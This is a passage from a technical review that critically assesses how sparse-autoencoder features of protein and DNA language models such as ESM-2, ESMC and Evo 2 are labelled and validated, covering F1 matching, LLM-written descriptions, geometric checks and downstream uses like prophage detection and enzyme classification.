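The feature found both positions in all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, so the change took it from the bottom of the scale to the top:

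| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall per residue | 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Recall per domain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The adjusted score does not penalize a feature for covering only a small part of a domain. One active residue per domain is enough for full recall, so a feature for two positions and a feature for the entire domain can both get a perfect score and the same name. For the two-position feature, the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" is correct but too broad, because it leaves out which two of the roughly 180 residues matter and why.

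A feature can also score well while being active mostly in proteins that lack the domain, because precision is calculated over residues and recall over domains. Suppose ten proteins each contain a certain domain of 200 residues. A feature is active on the whole domain in two of them, on one residue of the domain in each of the other eight, and on one residue in each of 100 unrelated proteins. Its precision is 408/508, or 0.80, its recall is 1, and its adjusted F1 is 0.89, but only ten of the 110 proteins in which it is active have the domain. The cut-off of 0.5 is also lenient. A feature that is active in every domain passes if slightly more than a third of its active residues are inside the domains.

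All three features in one cluster matched the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, barrel-shaped proteins that take up nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. The first had an F1 of 0.998 and responds almost exclusively to these receptors. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 and respond to beta barrels in general. Anyone who searched for the receptor by name would find all three and would need the scores to tell which one is specific to it.

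### Neurons and shuffled weights

By this measure, as many as 2,548 features in one layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the gap is smaller when measured as a share, at 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, and it was up to 143 for features and only 15 for neurons. Simon and Zou tested only the high end of each neuron's range, so they could have missed neurons that represent a concept by strongly negative activations. Even with SAE features, about two thirds of the 433 concepts had no match.

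As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and bias vectors, trained new SAEs on the resulting network and repeated the whole comparison. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds closely tracked a single amino acid, such as glycine. They are the protein equivalent of the "trainers" feature in the untrained Pythia model, because the shuffled network's activations still encode which amino acid is in the input.

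This helps explain why Heap and colleagues could hardly tell trained from random language models by their label scores, while Simon and Zou found a complete separation. "The word *trainers*" counts as a good label for a language feature, and "glycine" presumably would too, but the 433 concepts do not include the amino acids themselves. Most of them depend on a residue's surroundings, which a network that only passes on letters cannot recognise. The control also partly answers the worry that the adjusted F1 is lenient, because the score produced no matches in a network that had learned nothing about proteins.

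A match with Swiss-Prot doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2 uses three features that are active on repeats like those in collagen, where every third residue is glycine. When they raised the activation of these features on one glycine in a short sequence, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden residue three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in any setting affected only the position where they were raised. The result fits the labels well, but Simon and Zou tried only a few short sequences and one kind of pattern.

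### What a correlation of 0.72 measures

Simon and Zou estimate that Swiss-Prot concepts cover less than 20% of the features across the layers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features without a match and tested it on about 1,200 randomly chosen features. They left out features with fewer than 20 proteins in the top 30% of the activation range, so the results provide little evidence about rare features.

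For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins, chosen to cover the range from no activation to the maximum. Each row gave the protein's highest activation, the positions and letters of the active residues, and the protein's Swiss-Prot record, including its name, family, known sites and function. Claude wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary. To test the description, Simon and Zou gave it back to Claude with the records of other proteins and asked it to predict the highest activation in each, from 0 to 1. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

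This is far above the median of about 0.3 that Paulo and colleagues found for simulation on text, but the protein test is much easier. Claude predicted one number for a whole protein, so it never had to predict where the feature is active. It could also read the Swiss-Prot record. The best-scoring example in the paper is a feature for the Nudix box, a short pattern in a family of enzymes called Nudix hydrolases, with a correlation of 0.98. If the description mentions Nudix hydrolases and a record includes that name, Claude can predict a high activation without knowing anything about the sequence. According to the description, the feature also detects the metal-binding residues of the box. The correlation is no evidence for this, because the test would have given the same result if the feature were active somewhere else in the same proteins.

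The study also lacks the control that Chen recommends for text, in which the scorer receives another feature's description. It would be useful here because Claude saw all the test proteins in one table. About a quarter of them came from the top tenth of the feature's range. For many features, those proteins probably belong to one family, while the rest are a mixture. A scorer that ignored the description and gave high values to the most common family might do quite well.

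The quality of Claude's descriptions was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou suggest that Claude can therefore describe features that the annotations do not cover. One example is a feature for a particular helix built from repeated groups of six residues, for which Swiss-Prot has no annotation. That reading is plausible, but Claude still had information from the database when a feature matched no concept. Its table included protein names, families and written notes on function, none of which were among the 433 concepts.

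Simon and Zou's follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, matches features against more than 20 annotation sources and has a language model describe them. It also adds a check that does not use annotations, comparing the three-dimensional shape of the regions where a feature is active. If those regions have the same local structure in different proteins, the feature marks a consistent pattern, whatever its label.

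### Features that recognise families

Other early studies found that many protein features respond to one family of related proteins. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2's representations of single residues and of whole proteins. They also used transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. They compared features with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where, then gave the results to Claude. According to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, Claude added information such as protein names, families and related pathways. MIT News reports that the features most often encoded protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.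 In *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders*, Adams and colleagues (2025) also found many features strongly active only in specific families.

A family feature is easy to match with a database but hard to interpret. Members of a family descend from a common ancestor, so they share most of their annotations. Suppose the 40 enzymes in a family share a fold, bind the same helper molecule and catalyse the same reaction, and hardly any other protein has any of these properties. A feature that is active in exactly these 40 proteins will match all three properties equally well, so F1 scores are no help in choosing between them as labels. A language model that reads the same 40 records has no better basis for choosing.

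The Gene Ontology makes the choice even harder because its terms are nested. Any protein with "protein kinase activity" also has "kinase activity" and, more broadly, "transferase activity". A narrow feature can therefore match several terms, so counting matching terms overstates how many different things the features represent. Features of whole proteins also give only one value for the entire chain, so their labels cannot be checked against the location of a site.

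To settle what a family feature means, researchers need a protein that is an exception to the pattern, such as an unrelated enzyme that binds the same helper molecule. If the feature is also active at that enzyme's binding site, it probably represents binding; if not, the family is the better label. Such proteins serve the same purpose as the close counterexamples that Ma and colleagues use for text, but researchers can't always find or design one.

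### When the annotations enter training

All these studies train the SAE first and consult the databases afterwards. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *ProtSAE*. To avoid features that mix several biological concepts, they reserve one feature for each concept they care about before training and let the remaining features learn anything else.

A simple classifier learns to predict from the protein model's internal state which annotations a protein has. Each reserved feature then takes its encoder direction from the classifier. Training for reconstruction can change the strength of that direction but cannot turn it. Liu and colleagues noticed that the SAE still tended to reconstruct the state from the free features and neglect the reserved ones. They therefore raise a reserved feature whenever the classifier gives its concept a probability π above 0.5:

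$$z = \hat{z} + \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0.5]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar{z}_{\text{free}} - \hat{z})$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the feature's own activation and $\bar{z}_{\text{free}}$ is the average activation of the free features. If the average is 3, an activation of 1 rises to 3 and an activation of 4 stays at 4.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{annot}} L_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_{\text{axiom}} L_{\text{axiom}}$$

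The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises wrong predictions of the annotations. The third penalises violations of rules that experts have written into biological vocabularies, such as the rule that one function is a special case of another.

Liu and colleagues report that the reserved features fit their concepts better than features researchers pick from an ordinary SAE after training, and that reconstruction remains accurate. One would expect the better fit, since the reserved features were trained on the annotations. If it holds for new proteins, it shows that the model's state contains the information, as an ordinary classifier could also show, but not that an SAE would find the concept without supervision. ProtSAE may well be the better tool for detecting a known function or steering a model towards it, but the annotations are not an independent check on its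 reserved features.

### A check from the shape of the protein

Database entries often describe a whole domain, while a feature may respond to one bend in it. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) tests whether a protein's local shape predicts where a feature is active. They trained their own SAEs on ESM-2-8M, again with 10,240 features per layer. They took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, at most one from each group of similar sequences, so that no large family could dominate the results.

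Setlur and colleagues take each protein's predicted structure from the AlphaFold database and, for each residue, look at a window of 21 residues. They reduce each window to 44 numbers, which describe how the chain bends and twists, how flat it is, which residues are in contact and, roughly, which amino acids are present. They then train a classifier to predict from these numbers where a given feature is active. As a baseline, they shuffle the active positions within each protein 100 times. They call a feature annotated if its real score is significantly higher than the shuffled scores after correction for the number of features tested.

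They ran the same kind of test with other sources of information. One was InterPro, which combines several protein databases, both at the level of whole proteins and at the level of residues. The others were a residue's position in the chain and short sequence motifs. The table gives the share of features that each source annotated:

| Source | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro, whole proteins | 56% | 57% | 57% |
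| InterPro, residues | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Position in the chain | 62% | 79% | 71% |
| Sequence motifs | 69% | 78% | 77% |
| Local geometry | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Any of these | 87% | 94% | 95% |

As Setlur and colleagues point out, significance shows only that a prediction is better than chance, so these percentages do not mean that geometry explains 93% of the features in layer 4. A feature is typically active on about 1% of a protein's residues, so random guessing gives an average precision of about 0.01. A classifier that reached 0.03 could be clearly significant and still be wrong about most of the residues it picked. The baseline is much higher for InterPro at the level of whole proteins, where shuffled data already gives an F1 of about 0.5, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the sources.

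The row for position suggests that the test is easy to pass. Position alone was significant for 62–79% of features, but few biologists would accept "near the start of the chain" as an explanation for most features. The shuffling may contribute to this because it scatters active residues, which often lie next to one another. A predictor that is high along one stretch of the chain can coincide with a block of active residues by chance, and the scattered versions do not show how often that happens. Moving the whole block to a new place in the chain would give a stricter baseline. Setlur and colleagues ran another strict check in layer 4 by retraining the classifiers on shuffled data, and lost only about 0.3% of the significant features. That check rules out overfitting by the classifier but uses the same kind of shuffling.

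The 44 "geometry" numbers include amino-acid composition, so they do not measure geometry alone. Features with the same InterPro label often differed in the local shape they responded to, so geometry can supply some of the detail that the adjusted F1 does not capture. When the researchers removed features with a geometric annotation, the model's predictions of which residues touch each other shifted in the direction the annotation implied. This is evidence that at least some of these features affect ESM-2's structural predictions.

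### Biohub's 16,384 descriptions

The largest labelling project for a protein model so far labelled features of ESMC. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released the model on 27 May together with the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. ESMC was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and its largest version has 6 billion parameters. Biohub published SAEs for every layer and in several sizes, but according to its *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, only one has feature descriptions. That SAE has 16,384 features, takes its input from layer 60 of the largest model and keeps 64 features active at each residue. The Atlas uses the same SAE, so people who browse its proteins by feature depend on these descriptions.

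Candido, Hayes and colleagues present the system in the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* (2026). Seungwoo Yoo's slides on the preprint outline the labelling process. Several GPT-5 agents examined the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate a feature most, along with each protein's secondary structure (its helices and strands) and functional annotations. They proposed a description, then repeatedly tested and revised it. The process held out some proteins, so each description also had to fit proteins the agents had not used to write it. This design is better than labelling in a single pass, for the same reasons that SAGE improves on one-pass labels for text.

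The published material gives much less information about how well the descriptions did. Biohub's table of the results, *ESMC SAE Features*, has columns for the description, the category, the most strongly activating proteins and the most similar features, but none for a label score. Yoo's slides mention the held-out proteins but give no result for them. Biohub's model card and its code repository, *A world model of protein biology*, include no accuracy figure for the descriptions either. Users can't tell from these sources what share of the 16,384 descriptions would pass a prediction test, or how they compare with shuffled descriptions.

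The closest thing to a quality measure in the table is a threshold for each feature. Biohub says users can rely on a feature's description when its activation is above this threshold. For the first 18 features, the threshold is less than 5% of the feature's maximum activation. If the threshold and maximum are on the same scale, Biohub is claiming that these descriptions are reliable over almost the whole range of activations. That would be a strong result, given that Paulo and Belrose found signs that text features respond to different things when weakly and strongly active. But Biohub doesn't explain in the table's documentation how it chose the thresholds or what level of accuracy they guarantee.

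The entries vary in how specific they are. The description of feature 0 names the Nudix box, gives its sequence pattern, and adds that the feature also responds to similar acidic patterns in other enzymes that bind magnesium. Feature 7 marks one position in every seven along coiled coils, which are long helices wound around each other. A biologist could test either description on a new sequence in minutes. Feature 14 is said to highlight a protein's main functional region, which may be the core of a folded domain or a short binding pattern in a disordered stretch. Almost every protein has a region that fits this description, but the feature is active in only about 4% of the 208 million proteins in UniRef90, a large collection of sequences, so the description must leave out whatever makes the feature selective.

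*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the features to predict enzyme classes and counts their descriptions by category. The largest groups are structural motifs (3,096), sites where a protein binds another molecule, or ligand (2,984), and domains (2,254). Another 1,189 descriptions concern catalytic function. Only about 270 of the 16,384 fall outside the paper's eleven categories. By contrast, nearly half of the features in the DECODE study of a language model were noisy. ESMC's features may be cleaner because protein families are more regular than text. The agents may also have written descriptions whether or not they had found a pattern, as other explainers do.

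InterPLM's F1 scores tested features against Swiss-Prot, but the agents that described ESMC's features used the database as part of their source material, so agreement between their descriptions and Swiss-Prot is not an independent check. An independent test would need information the agents did not have, such as new laboratory results or protein families missing from their examples. It should also measure how well the descriptions predict activations at individual residues, which Simon and Zou's test of Claude's descriptions did not do.

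The reliance on Swiss-Prot also leaves gaps. *ESMC SAE Features* includes a warning that the descriptions may be incomplete, especially for features with complex meanings or little activation in Swiss-Prot. In the table, feature 10, for certain helices in transporter proteins, has a maximum activation of 25.8 in UniRef90 and 24.5 in the well-annotated subset of Swiss-Prot that Biohub lists, so the agents probably saw good examples. Feature 1, described by the agents as flexible segments of secreted and cell-surface proteins, has a maximum of 18.8 in UniRef90 but 12.9 in the subset, where the fourth-highest protein reaches only 7.8, so the proteins that activate it most strongly may not have been used to write its description.

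Biohub has informal evidence that the descriptions are useful. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Candido says that an agent can predict an uncharacterised protein's function fairly well from the descriptions of its active features, and that the preprint does not cover this. Even if the results were quantified, such a test would measure the descriptions as a set, not the accuracy of each one. A protein hundreds of residues long activates many features, so an agent could predict its function correctly from a few accurate descriptions even if others were wrong.

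### Several groups within one dictionary entry

Giving a feature a single description also assumes that the feature represents one thing. Goodfire's *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds* examines this for 24 entries of a sparse dictionary trained on the same layer of ESMC. The entries can respond positively or negatively, so the dictionary seems to differ from Biohub's. For each entry, Goodfire sampled residues that produce a strong response and plotted them along the three directions in which they vary most. Most of the plots have a dense middle with a few arms, and the arms contain a median of 27.5% of the points.

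Residues in different arms can have different annotations. In entry 8177, 30.1% of the annotated residues in one arm carry the annotation DUF1214, compared with 0.7% in the other arms, a ratio of 44. Goodfire had defined the arms on half of the proteins, and when it repeated the calculation on the other half, the ratio fell to 16. The drop shows how much fitting inflated the first ratio, but a sixteenfold difference is still large. The annotation is not very informative, since DUF stands for "domain of unknown function", meaning that curators have recognised the family but don't know what it does.

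The number of arms is weaker evidence than the difference in annotations. Goodfire's method tries between two and six arms and keeps the number that repeats best, so it cannot return a single arm. The calculation also ignores residues without annotations, and because Goodfire divided the proteins by identifier, related proteins could again end up in both halves. A difference in annotations doesn't prove that an entry mixes unrelated concepts either, because the arms could be branches of one large family that share a property no database records. Goodfire measured only which annotations co-occur with the activations and did not edit the model, so the results can't show whether ESMC treats the arms differently.

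Some of Biohub's descriptions suggest similar groups. The description of feature 9 starts with collagen repeats, then adds membrane-spanning helices and stretches rich in proline and glycine. The feature is active in about a quarter of the proteins in UniRef90. The agents may have described three real groups, or they may have combined three guesses because no single guess covered all the examples. Testing each part of the description separately on new proteins would help show which is right.

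## Labelled features in the hands of other researchers

Most of the evidence on labels so far comes from people who trained the SAEs or wrote the labels. Other researchers have begun to use learned features in their own work, for example to find viral DNA in bacteria, classify enzymes and study mutations. These studies show that some features are useful, but they provide less evidence about whether the labels are correct, because a program can use a feature without its label.

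### The prophage feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome language model trained on DNA from organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe an SAE for the 7-billion-parameter version. The SAE has 32,768 features and keeps an average of 64 active at each base. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company trained SAEs on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting on first inspection.

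Brixi and colleagues used concept-first search to find features for concepts they had chosen in advance. One concept was the prophage, the DNA of a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) that has become part of a bacterium's chromosome. They took 100 random genomes of bacteria and archaea in which the program geNomad had marked the prophages. They cut out stretches of 100,000 bases centred on these regions and picked the feature, f/19746, whose average activation differed most between the prophage and the DNA around it.

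The feature was more active on prophages than on equally long stretches of other DNA from the same genomes. That comparison seems to use the same 100 genomes as the search, so it partly repeats the test that selected the feature. In a more independent check, the feature was also active on *E. coli* prophages annotated in a different database, including the degraded prophage CPZ-55.

The feature is also active in a CRISPR array, where bacteria store short pieces of foreign DNA, often from phages, between copies of a repeated sequence. Brixi and colleagues scrambled the stored pieces, and the activation pattern did not change. When they instead replaced the repeats with different scrambled sequences, the pattern disappeared. They conclude that Evo 2 associates the stored pieces with phages and has not simply memorised phage DNA. The experiment also shows that the label "prophage" is incomplete,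 since in a CRISPR array the feature responds even to scrambled DNA if it follows the right repeats.

Goodfire captioned the feature "Evo 2 learned to identify prophage sequences". Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets the public browse features alongside known concepts, ranked by F1 score. Brixi and colleagues suggested that such features could improve genome annotation and help find unexplored biological systems. Their evidence was three regions where the feature was highly active but geNomad had not marked a phage. The regions contained genes associated with prophages, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a chromosome. Other mobile DNA carries integrases too, so these genes alone do not show that the regions are prophages.

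### The same feature on 80 other genomes

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true yes-or-no answers, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Unlike plain accuracy, it gives no credit for answering "no" everywhere in a genome that is mostly not prophage. The table compares the feature with a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal state and with four dedicated programs:

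| Method | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| PHASTER | 0.786 |
| Classifier on Evo 2 | 0.680 |
| Evo 2's prophage feature | 0.636 |
| PhiSpy | 0.585 |
| VirSorter2 | 0.387 |

This is a good result for a single feature. The classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled pieces of phage and bacterial DNA, did only slightly better, and two of the dedicated programs did worse.

The average hides large differences between genomes. In some, the feature was active almost only in prophages. In others, it was active at a low level throughout, or only in scattered places unrelated to prophages. The original search could not rule this out, because a feature that works very well in 60 genomes and not at all in 40 can still have the largest average difference. Someone with a newly sequenced bacterium could not tell from the label "prophage" which kind of genome they had.

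Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations. Evo 2's training data may have included too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or the model may spread the prophage signal over several features, of which researchers have identified only one. Another possible cause is noise from running the SAE on the finished model, since the SAE's training data came from an intermediate version of Evo 2.

The 0.636 also depends on how the researchers processed the activations. They rescaled the signal for each genome, smoothed it, merged neighbouring hits and discarded short ones. These steps raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680, so the feature's raw activations would probably locate prophages much less accurately.

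geNomad, the program that supplied the annotations for finding the feature, also had the highest score, so the feature would be most valuable if it found prophages that geNomad misses. A related check by Lindsey and colleagues suggests caution about such finds. They reviewed 305 regions that at least two of their genome-model detectors had flagged outside the known prophages, and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the other 191 had only weak traces of phage genes or were other kinds of mobile DNA. The 22 likely phages also show that the reference annotations are incomplete, so all the scores in the table may be slightly too low.

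### Short DNA sequences from five species

CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) tested the Evo 2 SAE on a task its makers had not chosen. The institute maintains an atlas of predicted links between genes and the proteins that regulate them, and wanted to know whether the features could help check these links. It took 1,500 DNA sequences of 200 letters each from three plants and two mammals, and trained simple classifiers to sort them from their feature activations.

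One test was to distinguish promoters, the stretches of DNA just before genes where much of their regulation happens, from the beginnings of genes. The AUROC was 0.889 in arabidopsis (a small weed common in plant research), 0.763 in potato, 0.636 in rice, 0.545 in humans and 0.500, or chance, in mice. CAIRN Institute concludes that the SAE can reliably recognise kinds of DNA in the atlas's plants. That overstates the result for rice, where a random promoter would rank above a random gene sequence less than two thirds of the time.

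The features were much better at telling species apart. They perfectly separated plant promoters from mammal promoters, and rice promoters from those of either of the other two plants. For human versus mouse promoters, the AUROC was 0.774. But the features could not show whether a regulator activates or represses a gene, with an AUROC of 0.506 in arabidopsis and 0.570 in humans. With 50 genes of each kind, chance could easily produce 0.570. CAIRN Institute points out that the promoter probably doesn't contain this information, since one regulator can activate a gene that another represses. This failure therefore does not count against the SAE.

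The SAE may not be the cause of the poor results in mammals either. Many mammalian promoters are rich in C and G, and this composition often continues into the gene, so the two groups of sequences are similar. The classifiers may also have missed information. CAIRN Institute counted 3,565 features that differed between human and mouse promoters with a Cohen's *d* above 0.8. If activations follow a bell curve, one such feature alone gives an AUROC of about 0.71, so a classifier using thousands of them should score above 0.774 unless nearly all of them carry the same information. Arabidopsis and potato promoters differed on only 345 features, but the classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.906. With 32,768 features and 100 promoters, a classifier can easily fit accidental differences.

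Other studies got more encouraging results with *E. coli* and human DNA. Using sequences of 8,192 letters, Brixi and colleagues found features for the coding regions of human genes and their boundaries. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Evo 2 features were more interpretable than the model's raw internal state in 42 of 55 tests with human genome annotations. A feature can therefore match human genome annotations in long sequences even if a classifier gets little from 200-letter sequences.

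### Enzyme classes from ESMC features

Hu and colleagues used the 16,384 described features of the protein model ESMC to predict what enzymes do. The Enzyme Commission system sorts enzymes by the reactions they catalyse, from seven broad classes down to very specific ones. The task was to place microbial enzymes from Swiss-Prot in one of 161 classes at the third level. For each protein, the researchers averaged each feature over the residues. They then predicted the class from the identity of the 64 strongest features, the averages themselves (the "weights"), or both.

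They compared the results with BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known protein and copies its class, and with a classifier that used patterns of three amino acids. The second column gives the share of 974 test proteins for which the correct class was among the five best guesses:

| Method | Best guess correct | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of three amino acids | 57.3% | 68.8% |
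| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| The 64 strongest features | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Weights | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Strongest features and weights | 85.6% | 90.5% |

The abstract describes this as prediction "without task-specific training". Hu and colleagues did not retrain ESMC or the SAE, but they did train a logistic regression on 3,894 enzymes with known classes. It takes the features as input and learns which of them indicate which class.

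The features' advantage over BLASTp comes from proteins for which BLASTp found no match. There were 123 of these, and the table counts them all as errors. When Hu and colleagues divided the test proteins by their similarity to the training set, BLASTp did better in every band where it had matches:

| Similarity to the training set | Proteins with a BLASTp match | BLASTp, top five | Weights, top five |
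|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 594 | 92.6% | 68.8% |
| 0.20–0.30 | 80 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| 0.30–0.40 | 44 | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| 0.40–0.50 | 28 | 100% | 86.4% |
| 0.50–0.65 | 19 | 100% | 90.7% |
| 0.65 or more | 86 | 100% | 97.8% |

The feature results in the two tables do not agree. The first table gives an overall figure of 89.9% for the weights, but their bands in the second table imply at most 77%, even if the classifier was right about every protein without a match. BLASTp's bands do average to its overall 82.7% when proteins without a match count as errors. At least one set of figures for the weights must be wrong or come from different proteins.

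BLASTp leads on matched proteins whichever set is right. With the 64 strongest features, the correct class was in the top five for 62.1% of proteins without a match and 88.5% of proteins overall. This implies 92.3% for proteins with a match, compared with 94.6% for BLASTp. It therefore makes sense to use the features as a backup. Using BLASTp where it finds a match and the 64 strongest features elsewhere would give a top-five accuracy of about 90.5%, the same as the best feature-based method.

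The features carry some information beyond close resemblance. In a harder test, the researchers left out an entire third-level class and asked the classifier to place its members in one of the seven broad classes. It was right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for patterns of three amino acids. The study did not include a classifier trained directly on ESMC's internal state, so we cannot tell from the results whether the SAE improved the predictions or only preserved what ESMC already contained.

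Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins as possible enzymes. They selected these without using the features, by searching the names of known protein domains for words such as "kinase" and "hydrolase". The counts in their table of enzyme classes add up to 24,567, which leaves 145,292 groups without a class.

### Accuracy without the descriptions

The accuracy of the enzyme classifier says nothing about the accuracy of the descriptions. For a protein with feature values $f_j$, a logistic regression gives class *c* the score

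$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj} f_j$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. It learns the weights $w_{cj}$ from the feature values and the known classes. No description appears anywhere in the calculation. If someone shuffled all 16,384 descriptions, so that the one for a hydrolase feature now belonged to a feature for collagen, the best-guess accuracy would still be 78.9%, or 85.6% with the weights added. The same is true of the prophage feature, whose MCC would be 0.636 under any name, and of the tests by CAIRN Institute.

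Shuffling would ruin the explanations, which Hu and colleagues present as the main advantage of their method. They found that many descriptions of the features that best indicated each enzyme class made biochemical sense. For hydrolases, the top feature's description concerns the arrangement of the catalytic site in a large family of these enzymes. This is weaker support than it seems, because the descriptions, the test enzymes and their classes all draw on Swiss-Prot. A feature that is active mainly on hydrolases would probably get a description that mentions them, even if it didn't respond to the catalytic site.

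The top feature also explains little of the prediction. Hu and colleagues measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Hydrolases make up 23% of the enzymes, so the initial uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase is 0.53 in natural-log units. The top feature removes 0.025 of this, or about 5%. The classifier must be combining many features, so a biologist who reads one or two plausible descriptions learns only a small part of the reason for its answer.

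A feature can also have a good label but be of little use for the task. Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026), in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, trained their own SAE on Evo 2 to remove false reports of large insertions and deletions in human genomes. Accepting every report gave an F1 score of 93.8%. Filtering by the features lowered it to 91.1%, and a neural network that used the features reached 92.4%. A simple classifier with 15 ordinary measurements, such as the number of DNA reads that support a report, reached 95.7%.

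Yet one of the SAE's features seems to represent Alu elements, sequences of about 300 letters that occur over a million times in the human genome. Of the deletions that activated the feature, 98.7% overlapped an Alu element, which Kalra and colleagues checked with RepeatMasker, a separate program for finding repeated DNA. Unlike the F1 scores, this check at least concerns the label, but the share of Alu elements among the other deletions is needed to show how selective the feature is.

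### Mutations and melting temperatures

Two studies of mutations come closer to testing what a feature means. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* starts with features that match annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site" (ATP supplies kinases with phosphate), then examines mutations whose effects laboratories had already measured. The more positions at which a mutation pushed one of these features below its normal activation, the more function the protein had lost. The SAE had not been trained on the laboratory results. In five sets of kinase measurements, the suppressed activations were concentrated in subdomain IX, a region where damage is known to impair the enzyme severely.

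The labels determine which features count in this study, so shuffling them could change the result. A comparison with shuffled labels would help show whether the result depends on the labels. It might not, because a harmful mutation may disturb the model's whole internal state and suppress many unrelated features, in which case features with any label would predict the damage about equally well.

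Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, studied which features predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. They fine-tuned a small ESM-2 model on 522 nanobodies and trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model. On 147 test nanobodies, a linear model based on the SAE's features had a rank correlation of 0.787 with the measured temperatures, compared with 0.780 for one based on the fine-tuned model's internal state. The SAE therefore kept the useful information but did not noticeably add to it. The enzyme study did not compare features with the model's internal state in this way.

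The researchers interpreted the most important features by hand. Some marked residues that biologists already associate with stability, including one of the two that form a chemical bond holding the nanobody together. Several of the 20 features they examined had no clear interpretation, although the linear model relied on them too.

Murakami and colleagues then used physical simulations to estimate how nine mutations would affect stability. The simulations matched the linear model on the direction of the effect for eight of them. If each case were a coin toss, eight or more matches would occur only 2% of the time, but the cases are not independent, because the mutations come from three nanobodies and most are at neighbouring positions. The sizes of the effects matched less well. One feature marked a methionine at position 41, and the simulations also ranked that position above its two neighbours,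 but the linear model predicted a larger benefit at position 42. The simulations support the idea that the marked position matters, but they do not test the researchers' explanation that methionine fills a gap in the protein's core.

Features can also help design proteins. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025), changing feature activations produced the best variants in five of six design tasks. The researchers interpreted the features behind the successful designs afterwards, so wrong interpretations would not have affected the designs.

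### Tests that depend on the label

A test can evaluate a label only if changing the label could change the result. The enzyme task could become such a test if a language model had to name a protein's enzyme class from the descriptions of its active features, without the protein's sequence, its name or any trained weights. The model would then repeat the task with the descriptions shuffled among features that are active about equally often. Any drop in accuracy would show how much the descriptions contribute, but not which ones are correct, because a few good descriptions could account for most of the drop.

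For an individual label, the most useful proteins are again the exceptions to the pattern. Suppose a feature is active at the ATP-binding site of every kinase in a collection. Its label could be "ATP-binding site" or "this part of a kinase". Ordinary kinases fit both, but some relatives of kinases have lost the ability to bind ATP, and many unrelated proteins can bind it:

| Protein | "ATP-binding site" | "This part of a kinase" |
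|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kinase | Active | Active |
| Relative of kinases that cannot bind ATP | Inactive | Active |
| Unrelated protein that binds ATP | Active | Inactive |

Only the last two rows can distinguish between the labels, and even a large collection of ordinary kinases would not help. The prediction must also specify the residues where the feature should be active, because activity elsewhere in the protein would not support either label.

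*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures and functions, applies a simpler rule to a whole dictionary. It compares features with 562 Swiss-Prot concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A feature gets a label only if it predicts the concept better than an equally large untrained dictionary does in proteins set aside for testing. This rule addresses chance matches and patterns that any random dictionary would pick up, which are two of the main worries about labels.

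For an SAE trained on ESMC's output, 21.3% of the features that were ever active passed the *RumiFold* rule. Biohub's agents described every feature in their ESMC dictionary. The figures are not directly comparable, because the dictionaries differ and the agents could describe patterns that Swiss-Prot does not list. But a *RumiFold* label at least means the feature passed a test.

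## Finding concepts that no database names

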